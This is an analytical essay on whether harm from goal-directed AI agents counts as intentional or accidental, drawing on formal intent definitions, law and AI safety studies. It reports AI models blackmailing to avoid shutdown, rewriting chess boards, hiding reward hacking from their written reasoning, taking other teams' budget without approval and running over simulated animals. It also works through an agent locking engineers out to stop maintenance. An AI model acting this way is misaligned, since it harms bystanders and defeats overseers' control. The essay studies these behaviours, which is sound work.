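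A plan in a file might have no effect on what the agent does. If the plan does guide the agent, changing it should change the agent's behavior. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) applied a similar test inside language models. It read out the models' sub-goals, intervened, and checked whether the text the models then generated agreed with the target sub-goal.

Even so, planning is an imperfect marker for causes that adapt, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without planning. Definitions may also mention intent for other reasons, such as helping an organisation decide whom to punish. Conscious purpose is more relevant to that decision, because many people would see little point in punishing something that experiences nothing.

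### A definition that researchers can test

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by what would remove an agent's reason to act. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

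In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start the fire if something else were certain to destroy the car. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Steps towards a goal also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, to operate the espresso machine and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes.

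The basic definition has to be refined to allow for outcomes that are sufficient reasons only in combination. For example, Alice may give to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and reduces her tax, although no single benefit would persuade her. The definition also has to exclude outcomes that happen by luck. If a spy sends signals to lead submarines into minefields, but one submarine misses the signal and enters a minefield at random, the spy didn't intentionally cause it to enter.

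The formal version uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how they affect one another. Some variables represent the agent's decisions, and others represent utility, meaning how good the result is for the agent. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and EU(π) is the utility that the agent can expect from following it. In simplified notation, an agent that follows π intentionally causes the outcomes O if there are an alternative policy π′, a set of outcomes Y that includes O, and a set of circumstances W that includes the actual ones, such that:

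**EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in W)**

"Fixed" means that in the circumstances W, the outcomes in Y turn out as they would have under π, even though the agent follows π′. Y and W must also contain nothing superfluous. If the inequality would still hold after removing an outcome from Y, that outcome wasn't part of the reason for acting.

Suppose Bob's garage is worth £10,000 to him and the insurer would pay £30,000 if it burned down, so burning it gains him £20,000. If he would get the payment either way, leaving the garage alone would gain him £30,000, which is more than he gains by burning it. The inequality therefore holds, and he intended to get the payment. If only the destruction of Alice's car were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would gain him nothing, and the inequality would fail. The inequality also holds if both outcomes are guaranteed, but the payment alone is enough to satisfy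 it, so the destruction of the car doesn't count as intended.

The causal model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome it believes it cannot influence.

Investigators usually can't inspect an AI system's beliefs, so the definition also has a behavioural version. The investigator holds an outcome fixed and checks whether the agent changes what it does. If it does, the outcome was part of the reason for its original behaviour. In the blackmail experiment, researchers ran a similar test by removing the threat of shutdown, and the blackmail almost vanished. The two versions of the definition are equivalent only for an ideal agent, which always chooses the best policy however the world changes and departs from its default behaviour only when it gains something by doing so.

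### What the tests found

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural version to earlier results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. During one agent's training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers later placed a coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed its route, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

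They then tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, by adding a sentence that fixed an outcome and comparing the answers.

| Situation | What the researchers fixed | What GPT-4 then did | What the definition implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin.** GPT-4 advises calling for help instead. | An ambulance is already on its way. | It recommended chewing an aspirin. | GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help. |
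| **GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana".** It hints at the fruit. | The user says "banana". | It stopped hinting. | GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana". |
| **The same instructions** | The user says "apple". | It went on hinting at a banana. | GPT-4 did not intend the user to say "apple". |
| **A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive.** GPT-4 translates them. | The user already knows how to make C-4. | It refused to translate them. | Taken literally, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. |

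In a further test, GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first, then moved on to "banana", so it treated the first word as a step towards the second.

The explosives result looks wrong, and Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, in which case it had not intended to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have understood all along, and the word "C-4" changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, in which case it might have intended to teach the user. In either case, the added sentence changed more than the one fact it was meant to change. The same problem can affect replays of real incidents, because telling a model that its victim is real may also remind it that somebody cares about the victim.

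Under the behavioural version, almost any system that adapts can also count as having intent, as its inventors acknowledge. A thermostat stops heating if something else keeps the room warm, so it would count as intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues consider the definition more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. The test is therefore more useful for working out what a planning system was trying to achieve than for showing that a system plans.

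### The case for leaving intent to humans

Ayres and Balkin (2024) hold in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents "do not have intentions in the way that humans do". They think the law does not need such intentions, and that looking for them could leave victims without a remedy.

An American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Suppose a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to such a person. If the chatbot has no state of mind, a rule that depends on one might leave nobody liable. Ayres and Balkin would instead use objective standards, based on whether people behaved reasonably rather than on what they were thinking. They compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product, not to a reckless journalist. The designers' liability would depend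 on whether they took reasonable care in choosing training material, filtering harmful output and testing the system.

They also ask why the law ever requires proof of a mental state. One reason is that people who fear liability for honest mistakes may stop saying valuable things. AI programs have no political liberty to protect, and fear doesn't discourage them from speaking, so that reason doesn't apply to them. A company also shouldn't get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.

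If accident investigators adopted this position, they would classify goal-directed harm as an accident unless some human had wanted it. They could ignore machine minds and focus on questions they can answer, such as who chose the objective, who switched off the safeguards and who skipped the tests. A company could not escape blame by claiming that its product intended the harm. These large advantages don't depend on settling any philosophical dispute.

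However, a system can lack intentions "in the way that humans do" and still have plans that guide its actions. Ayres and Balkin would even ascribe intentions to AI programs where necessary, by presuming that the programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. That presumption could help a victim in court, but it would not help separate accidents from deliberate acts. A self-driving car's occasional misreadings are foreseeable, so many ordinary crashes would count as intentional.

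How much care is reasonable also depends on the danger. A developer who knows that a system looks for ways around restrictions has to take more precautions than one whose system fails at a steady rate. Whether the system plans therefore matters even if only humans can be liable, because it affects the risk they took.

Other legal scholars would give AI conduct a larger role. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. They cite experimental evidence that AI agents persist in goals and develop strategies, but they would not make the agents legal persons. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call AI agents a "new type of actor" and want developers to design them to obey human laws. Neither proposal requires showing that an AI system is conscious.

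### A warning from research on apes

Even if AI systems could have intentions, researchers might be too quick to see them. *Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI (2025), examines research on AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned to use 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Such moments persuaded many researchers that apes could form sentences. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" had 16 signs, but it repeated a request for an orange and had no grammatical structure.

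Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming. Much of the evidence is anecdotal, and many studies lack a hypothesis or a proper control condition. Researchers often have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and they use mental terms that their results don't justify.

One famous anecdote is that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind, so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Less well known is that a human researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included moves that were merely unexpected and might just have been bad. (Summerfield and colleagues accept the result for OpenAI's o3 model, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.)

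The cover story can also make ordinary confusion look sinister. A model told both to finish a set of sums and to shut down may waver between the two instructions, and researchers may describe this as resisting shutdown. Nobody would worry if a model wavered because it had to recommend one dessert but learned that another was better.

The most philosophical objection is that a language model has no single identity and can play many roles. An actor can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone, and the performance doesn't predict what the actor will do at home.

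These are strong reasons for caution, but Summerfield and colleagues think only that the methods used so far cannot support strong claims for or against scheming. They do not claim that it is impossible or even unlikely. They also accept that agents already adopt sub-goals that nobody gave them, such as downloading a software library to solve a coding problem. That is planning in roughly Bratman's sense. Some later work, including AISI's replays of the fake-accounts attack, is more rigorous.

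Comparing a model to an actor is a good argument against saying that it has a conscious purpose, but a weaker one against saying that it plans. An actor playing a burglar who really opens a stranger's safe has still got past the lock. A model that is playing a role may also drop it when the scenario changes, so a test in one scenario may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in another.

### Measuring goal-directedness

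A system can fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as:

**Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)**

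In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its measurements of each block's height are noisy, so it should measure several times. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height when that was its only task. They used the result to simulate how tall its towers would be if it fully used that ability. If towers averaged 15 cm with random choices and 18 cm with full use of the ability, a model whose towers averaged 17 cm would score two-thirds, because 17 is two-thirds of the way from 15 to 18.

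They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Encouraging the models to try harder in the prompt helped only somewhat.

These results suggest that not every language model is a relentless planner. But the models are now old, and the tests used harmless goals that researchers had supplied. A model with a low score could still plan around a safeguard, since it can pursue a goal on purpose without much effort. A high score isn't always desirable either. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles rely on partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

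Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise a measure that resembles a mathematical version of Dennett's idea. It rates a system as more goal-directed the better its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising for a goal. A mouse that heads steadily for cheese scores highly. But if every route leads into a black hole, wandering at random works as well as heading straight for the black hole, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it was trying to get there.

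It is also unclear how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse may want that piece of cheese, want any cheese, or just want to stop being hungry. Researchers who look inside the system instead of at its behaviour face the same problem, because they still have to specify which goals they are looking for. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

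Investigators need to be precise about a system's goal when they classify an incident. A system trying to "retrieve the data" would behave the same way as one trying to "retrieve the data by permitted means" until the permitted means ran out, so ordinary runs may never show which goal a system is pursuing. Engineers can still use an assumed goal to design a barrier, without claiming that the goal is an objective fact about the system, if it correctly predicts what the system will do after they add the barrier.

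### Why written reasoning is uncertain evidence

The reasoning that many models write out before they act may be an incomplete guide to their plans, because it can leave out what influenced them. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers slipped a hint about the answer into a question. Models frequently switched to the hinted answer, but their written reasoning often didn't mention the hint.

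Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly.

Google analysed the effect in a small run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving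 when it was probably getting worse.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

But leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with openly available models in which researchers added a different penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. The model still learned to take shortcuts, but its written reasoning misleadingly described solving the problem properly.

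A written plan to cause harm is therefore some evidence of purpose, especially if the system's actions follow the plan, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the system had no such purpose. The absence of a plan also doesn't prove that the system meant to conceal anything. Google's penalty discouraged certain words, so the model could have stopped using them without aiming to deceive its overseers. Investigators can learn more by changing the circumstances and observing what the system does, although that evidence has the problems shown by the explosives example.

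### How each meaning would classify the harm

If "intentional" requires conscious purpose, goal-directed harm by an AI system counts as an accident for now, because nobody can show that an AI system has conscious purposes. An agent that disables a nuclear plant's alarm to improve its performance score would then belong with equipment failures in the IAEA's table. This rule is simple and consistent with Ayres and Balkin's view of where to look for responsibility. But the classification might change if scientists discovered that the agent was conscious, even though the plant would need the same safeguards.

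Dennett's meaning would put far more events outside "accidents", including some caused by simple devices. The classification could also depend on how much the investigators understood. They might describe the agent as wanting a better score until an engineer found a simpler explanation in its code, and then reclassify the same event as a malfunction. A standard that used this meaning would need a threshold for how much better the goal-based explanation has to be than the alternatives.

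If a guiding plan is enough for intent, and the evidence shows that the agent disabled the alarm because this raised its score, then the agent is an intentional cause without malice. If a definition excludes only intended harm, as MIL-STD-882E's does, investigators would also have to show that the harm itself was part of the plan to rule out an accident. Some cases, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, would stay unresolved.

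## Does it matter whether the harm was a means or a side effect?

A harm may be necessary for an AI system's plan to work, or it may be a side effect of something else the plan requires. This difference determines whether some cases count as accidents under definitions that exclude only intended harm. It also affects which safeguards will work.

### Four routes to the same lockout

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep a service online, and the agent locks the company's engineers out of their accounts for an afternoon, which delays urgent repairs elsewhere. Nobody at the company wanted this. The lockout could have happened in at least four ways.

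| Role of the lockout | What the agent did | Did it intend the lockout? | Did it expect the lockout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final goal** | A fault in training had led it to pursue lockouts for their own sake, so it disabled the engineers' accounts. | Yes | Yes |
| **Means** | The engineers were about to take the service offline for maintenance, so it disabled their accounts to stop them. | Yes | Yes |
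| **Foreseen side effect** | The service was running out of memory, so it closed the login program on the same server, predicting that nobody would be able to log in. | No | Yes |
| **Unforeseen side effect** | It closed the login program for the same reason, but believed that nobody was using it. | No | No |

A strict definition would exclude harm that either the company or the agent intended, so the lockout would be an accident only if it was a side effect. The Canadian and Finnish definitions also require an accident to be unexpected, so if the agent's expectations counted, only the unforeseen lockout would qualify. If only the company's intentions count, all four are accidents.

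The blackmail in the fictional-company experiments was a means, because the threat was meant to stop the shutdown. But according to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), algorithms are likely to commit crimes more often as a side effect than as an aim, because they focus on one outcome and lack common sense.

### The doctrine of double effect

Philosophers and theologians have long argued about this distinction. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that killing an attacker in self-defence can be lawful if the defender intends only to save his own life.

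Traditional versions of the doctrine of double effect set four conditions. The act itself must be good or neutral, the person must intend only the good effect, the harm must not be the means to the good effect, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm. The usual example compares two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. The other attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will kill just as many civilians nearby. Many people think only the second pilot may go ahead.

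The doctrine doesn't excuse every side effect. Plausible versions also require people to keep the harm as small as they can and to look for less harmful alternatives. An agent that closed the login program when it could easily have moved it to another machine would fail that requirement, even though it didn't intend the lockout. So a harm that a safety standard classes as unintended may still be inexcusable.

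### A test with numbers

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) made the idea precise enough to calculate. An agent intended to affect an outcome if an alternative, usually doing nothing, would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome happened anyway. The agent intended the outcome itself only if it was also the best one the agent thought possible. A surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation therefore intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Ward and colleagues later built their own definition on this test, using much the same inequality.

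Suppose the agent gains 100 units of utility if the service stays online, loses 1 unit for taking any action, and neither gains nor loses utility from lockouts.

| Situation | The agent does nothing | The agent acts | The agent does nothing, but the lockout happens anyway | Did it intend the lockout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maintenance is due** | The engineers log in and take the service down. **Utility: 0** | It disables their accounts and the service stays online. **Utility: 99** | Nobody can log in to take the service down, so it stays online. **Utility: 100** | Yes, because 99 is less than 100. |
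| **Memory is short** | The service crashes. **Utility: 0** | It closes the login program and the service stays online. **Utility: 99** | Nobody can log in, but the login program still uses the memory, so the service crashes. **Utility: 0** | No, because 99 is more than 0. |

The engineers suffer the same lockout in both situations. If the lockout were going to happen anyway, the agent would have nothing left to do when maintenance is due, but the lockout would not help it at all when memory is short.

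Disliking the harm would not change either answer. If each lockout lowered an outcome's value to the agent by 10 units, disabling the accounts would be worth 89 and doing nothing with a guaranteed lockout would be worth 90, so the agent would still intend the lockout.

### How finely should anyone describe the harm?

The answer for the memory shortage depends on treating "the login program stops" and "the engineers are locked out" as separate outcomes. The agent did need the program to stop. If an investigator combines the two into one outcome, "the login system is down", then guaranteeing that outcome frees the memory and saves the service, so the lockout counts as intended even though nothing about the agent has changed.

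Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Philippa Foot, in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, illustrated it with a party of cave explorers. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of the cave, the water is rising behind him, and the explorers have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to argue that his death was merely a foreseen consequence of blowing him up.

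Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also found that whether someone intended a harm can depend on the choice of variables in the model. In a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit and kill one man, whose body will stop it. If the model separates the collision from the death, whoever diverts the trolley intended to hit the man but not to kill him, whereas if the model combines them, that person intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence, and suggest combining the two when the person cannot even imagine one without the other.

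The philosopher Warren Quinn drew the line differently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. He asked whether the agent deliberately involved the victims to further its purpose through their involvement, even if the harm itself wasn't useful. This test works fairly well for the AISI incident. Mythos 5's plan required the maintainers to accept its malicious code but didn't require the code to harm anyone, so the harm was a side effect if the plan is described finely enough. Quinn's view still places the incident among the more serious cases because the plan used the maintainers. The engineers in the memory shortage had no part in the agent's plan.

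### People judge harmful side effects differently

Investigators may also disagree because their view of a harm affects whether they call it intentional. Joshua Knobe, in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested this with a story about a company chairman who starts a programme only to make money. He knows it will also affect the environment, but doesn't care. Some people read that the programme would harm the environment, and others read that it would help. In the first group, 82% thought the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of the second group thought he had helped it intentionally.

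Each group had only 39 people, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026). A second experiment, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, gave a similar result, 77% compared with 30%. The chairman's reasons were the same in both of his stories, so both effects would count as unintended under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test.

One explanation is that people use "intentionally" partly to express blame. This is harmless in conversation, but it is a problem in a definition of "accident" because investigators might exclude an event from the accident figures just because it was shocking.

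This tendency probably extends to machines. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) found that people attributed much the same knowledge and desires to robots as to humans. They were also more inclined to think that an agent wanted a harm it had caused knowingly, though their average ratings of desire stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

Using an AI system as the judge might not help. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that language models showed Knobe's effect more strongly after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model for use.

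*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses agents' written reasoning to separate harm that an agent planned from harm it caused by mistake. It calls the planned kind "True Unintended Behaviors", presumably because the user didn't intend them. A side effect that the agent foresaw and ignored doesn't clearly fit either category.

### Systems that don't care

In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of indifference by having nine language models direct tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel. The models almost never hit rocks, which carried a 10-unit penalty, so they evidently understood the controls.

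When the instructions listed morality as one of the scoring criteria, the models drove over between 0.4% and 98.8% of the animals they met. Without that line, each of the eight models with usable results drove over at least 84%. Some models killed animals even when swerving carried no penalty.

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that every death was "a choice, rather than an accident", and the models did choose to drive on. The deaths were still unintended under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, because they did not help the harvest.

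*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a man who puts a bomb on his own aircraft to collect the insurance. He knows that the passengers will die, but their deaths earn him nothing, so by the same test he didn't intend them. Under what criminal lawyers call oblique intent, however, an English jury may find that a defendant intended a death that he knew was virtually certain.

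In Ashton's formal version, a side effect is obliquely intended if it is likely enough given either the action or the plan's success. The second condition covers deaths from a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding, because they are improbable overall but certain if the plan succeeds.

If a safety standard adopted oblique intent, the foreseen lockout would no longer count as an accident. Investigators would need to know only what the agent predicted, not what its goal was. But the standard would also count many ordinary harms as intended, such as the pain a dentist knows a patient will feel.

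### Why the difference matters for prevention

Suppose the company gives its engineers an emergency login that doesn't depend on the usual login program. In the memory shortage case, the agent still closes the login program, the service stays online, and the engineers use the emergency login. The agent loses nothing, so it has no reason to interfere. In the maintenance case, the engineers can use the emergency login to take the service down, so the agent has almost as much reason to disable it as it had to disable the accounts.

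Some safeguards against side effects also interfere with the agent's plan. If the company prevented the agent from closing the login program, the agent could no longer free the memory and would have a reason to look for a way around the block. Engineers can therefore check whether each safeguard takes away something the plan needs, without deciding how finely to describe the harm.

An alternative that earns slightly less reward can also prevent a side effect, but an indifferent system may need a penalty before it chooses that alternative. If moving the login program to a spare machine reduced the reward by 5 units, the agent would get 95 by moving it and 99 by closing it. Any penalty above 4 for causing a lockout would make moving it the better choice. When maintenance is due and there is no other way to keep the service online, the penalty would have to exceed 99 to prevent the lockout.

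Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, found a similar trade-off in one language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They had it compare goals by importance and harms by severity, then choose between causing a harm and losing a goal. The sum of the effects of importance and severity explained over half of the variation in choices that they had held back for testing. The model was more likely to choose harm when the goal was more important. In simulated office tasks, low rates of harm were mostly due to runs in which the model never reached a decision, so a low rate need not mean that a model refuses to cause harm.

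Writing a penalty that covers every possible side effect is hard. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising any change from the initial state of the environment, but pointed out that such a system would also resist changes that other people make. In the lockout example, it might try to stop the engineers' maintenance, so a penalty meant to prevent side effects could give it a reason to cause harm as a means. Penalising differences from what would have happened if the system had done nothing avoids this problem, but suddenly doing nothing can be dangerous, as when a robot is carrying a heavy box.

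Recent tests suggest that systems could avoid many side effects and still complete about as many tasks. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven models worked on email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised side effect. Among models that completed their tasks about equally often, the rate varied by a factor of 4.7. Many of these side effects may have been mistakes, since the rate was 38.8% on tasks designed to be ambiguous.

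In HarvestBench, the model that killed the fewest animals also harvested the most of its own crops. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 that its treatment of animals would be scored cut the share it drove over from 19% to 0.6%. With only a general line about morality, the share was about 3%, but adding four bullet points about driving raised it to 18%.

### When the system needs what someone else has

Some means are useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives resources, information and self-preservation as examples. An agent that keeps a service online needs computing power and money, and another team may have them.

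Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten models on seven office tasks of this kind. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service from being slowed down after its budget ran short. It could reduce the service's costs and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Strictly, the other team's loss is a side effect, because the agent would be just as well off if the credits came from nowhere. But the plan to take the credits depends on getting them, so the agent has a reason to break a rule that protects them.

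Across all tasks, the models took such shortcuts in 5.1% of runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, so that the task was impossible without the shortcut, the rate rose from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In another comparison, where the shortcut was always permitted, making it useless lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. These results suggest the models took shortcuts partly because the shortcuts were useful.

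Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts. When the budget was still 500 credits short after cost cuts, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then tried three simple remedies on the Gemini models in the blocked condition. They reminded the models of the policy, put the rule in the task instructions, or gave the models an approved way to report that they were stuck. Each remedy reduced the number of runs with shortcuts from 13 of 18 to 4. Most of the remaining cases were budget transfers, where the agent still had a tool that would solve its problem immediately.

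## Is it still an accident if the developer foresaw the risk and accepted it?

A developer that sees a model take another team's credits during testing has some warning of what its customers may face. If the developer releases the model anyway and someone suffers a loss, the developer did not want the loss but cannot call it a complete surprise. Under a definition based only on the developer's intent, the loss is still an accident. Some people who worry about AI think this definition is too lenient on developers.

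### The dispute over "accident" and "misuse"

Krueger (2023), a machine-learning researcher, makes the objection most bluntly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction). He expects careless deployment of any technology whose harms fall largely on outsiders, unless regulators step in. He argues that calling the result an accident absolves the people who researched, built and deployed the system, although they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. In his view, meaning well does not excuse them, and neither does failing to predict exactly how the system would fail.

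Krueger thought "misuse" was wrong too, because it suggests villains whose technology did just what they wanted. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

In a comment on the post on the online forum LessWrong, Steven Byrnes said he didn't see how the word "accident" absolved anyone, since people are blamed for accidents all the time. He gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and crashes into an IKEA. We would naturally say the driver did it accidentally, but nobody would think him blameless. Byrnes also mentioned the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. President Carter's commission on the meltdown had "accident" in its name but assigned plenty of blame, and nobody took the name to mean that the operators were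 innocent.

Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019 after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down. People call the crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought that "structural", the description Krueger preferred for most AI risk, was more likely than "accident" to excuse companies, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that people who blame particular developers will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

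Another commenter suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who heard about "recklessness risk" would look for reckless feelings in themselves, find none, and conclude that they weren't responsible. He added that the discussion would shift from the AI system's properties to the developers' psychology. His own objection to "accident" was that the word suits something minor, such as a broken plate, better than the end of the world.

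Krueger later clarified that he mainly objected to sorting every risk into either accident or misuse, and Byrnes agreed. For example, two countries could send AI systems to war and the crossfire could wipe out humanity without either country misusing its system or either system disobeying its designers. But Byrnes still wanted a way to tell newcomers that an AI system might kill everyone without any human wanting it to, because many of them assume that such a catastrophe requires a human villain.

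This narrowed the disagreement a good deal but didn't end it. Krueger wrote in one reply: "A known side-effect is not an accident", which is a claim about what the word means as well as about blame. Olivier Coutu, who sided with him, thought the remaining disagreement was over how far the word reduces blame. Byrnes accepted that it reduces blame somewhat, since a child who breaks a vase by accident deserves much less blame than one who smashes it deliberately. Nobody in the discussion had measured how listeners react, so the argument rested on whose examples sounded more natural.

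### Four grades of fault

Criminal law can recognize degrees of fault between acting on purpose and being blameless. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. The code grades fault by the defendant's state of mind. Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* calls this scheme dominant in American criminal law. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists the four grades from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

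LawShelf illustrates the top two with a woman who bombs an airliner to kill two of the hundred people on board. She kills those two purposely and the other 98 knowingly, because she knows they will die but isn't trying to kill them. The 98 deaths are a known side effect in Krueger's sense, and a prosecutor would not call them accidents.

Few developers are in that position. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that sometimes breaks into outsiders' computers when its permitted methods fail.

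| Grade | State of mind about the result | What the developer might have done |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | It is the person's conscious aim. | Sold the agent so that it would break into a rival's computers. |
| **Knowledge** | The person is aware that it is practically certain. | Read logs showing a break-in every day, and shipped the agent to more customers unchanged. |
| **Recklessness** | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. | Seen break-ins during testing, and skipped the safeguards to beat a competitor's launch. |
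| **Negligence** | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't. | Never tested what the agent does when it gets stuck. |

Only the case in the top row is misuse. Under most safety definitions, the other three would still be accidents if only the developer's intent counts. Krueger's rule would exclude at least the knowing case from accidents, and probably the reckless one.

That rule awkwardly treats the harm as an accident if the company never tested its agent, but not if the company tested it and found the fault. Liability insurance has a similar problem because it excludes expected harm. Krueger could answer that he would blame both companies, which the Code allows, but then whether the harm was an accident would no longer determine whether a company is to blame.

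A developer that knows about a harmful tendency isn't automatically reckless either. To be reckless under the Code, it must disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that finds the fault, restricts the agent's internet access and watches its logs has not obviously disregarded the risk. This also answers part of Bensinger's worry. Researchers may not feel reckless, but a court can look at what the test results showed them and what they did next.

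### Accepting the harm

Many civil-law countries, including Germany and Italy, make a distinction that the American scheme lacks. Under *dolus eventualis*, people who foresee that they may cause a harm and accept it count as acting intentionally, even if they would much rather it didn't happen. People who foresee the same harm but seriously trust that it won't occur are only negligent.

In a German case from 1955, two men planned to rob an acquaintance and first thought of choking him with a leather strap. They realised that the strap might kill him, so they took a sandbag to stun him instead. The sandbag burst, they used the strap after all, and he died. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld their convictions for murder, even though they had tried to avoid killing him.

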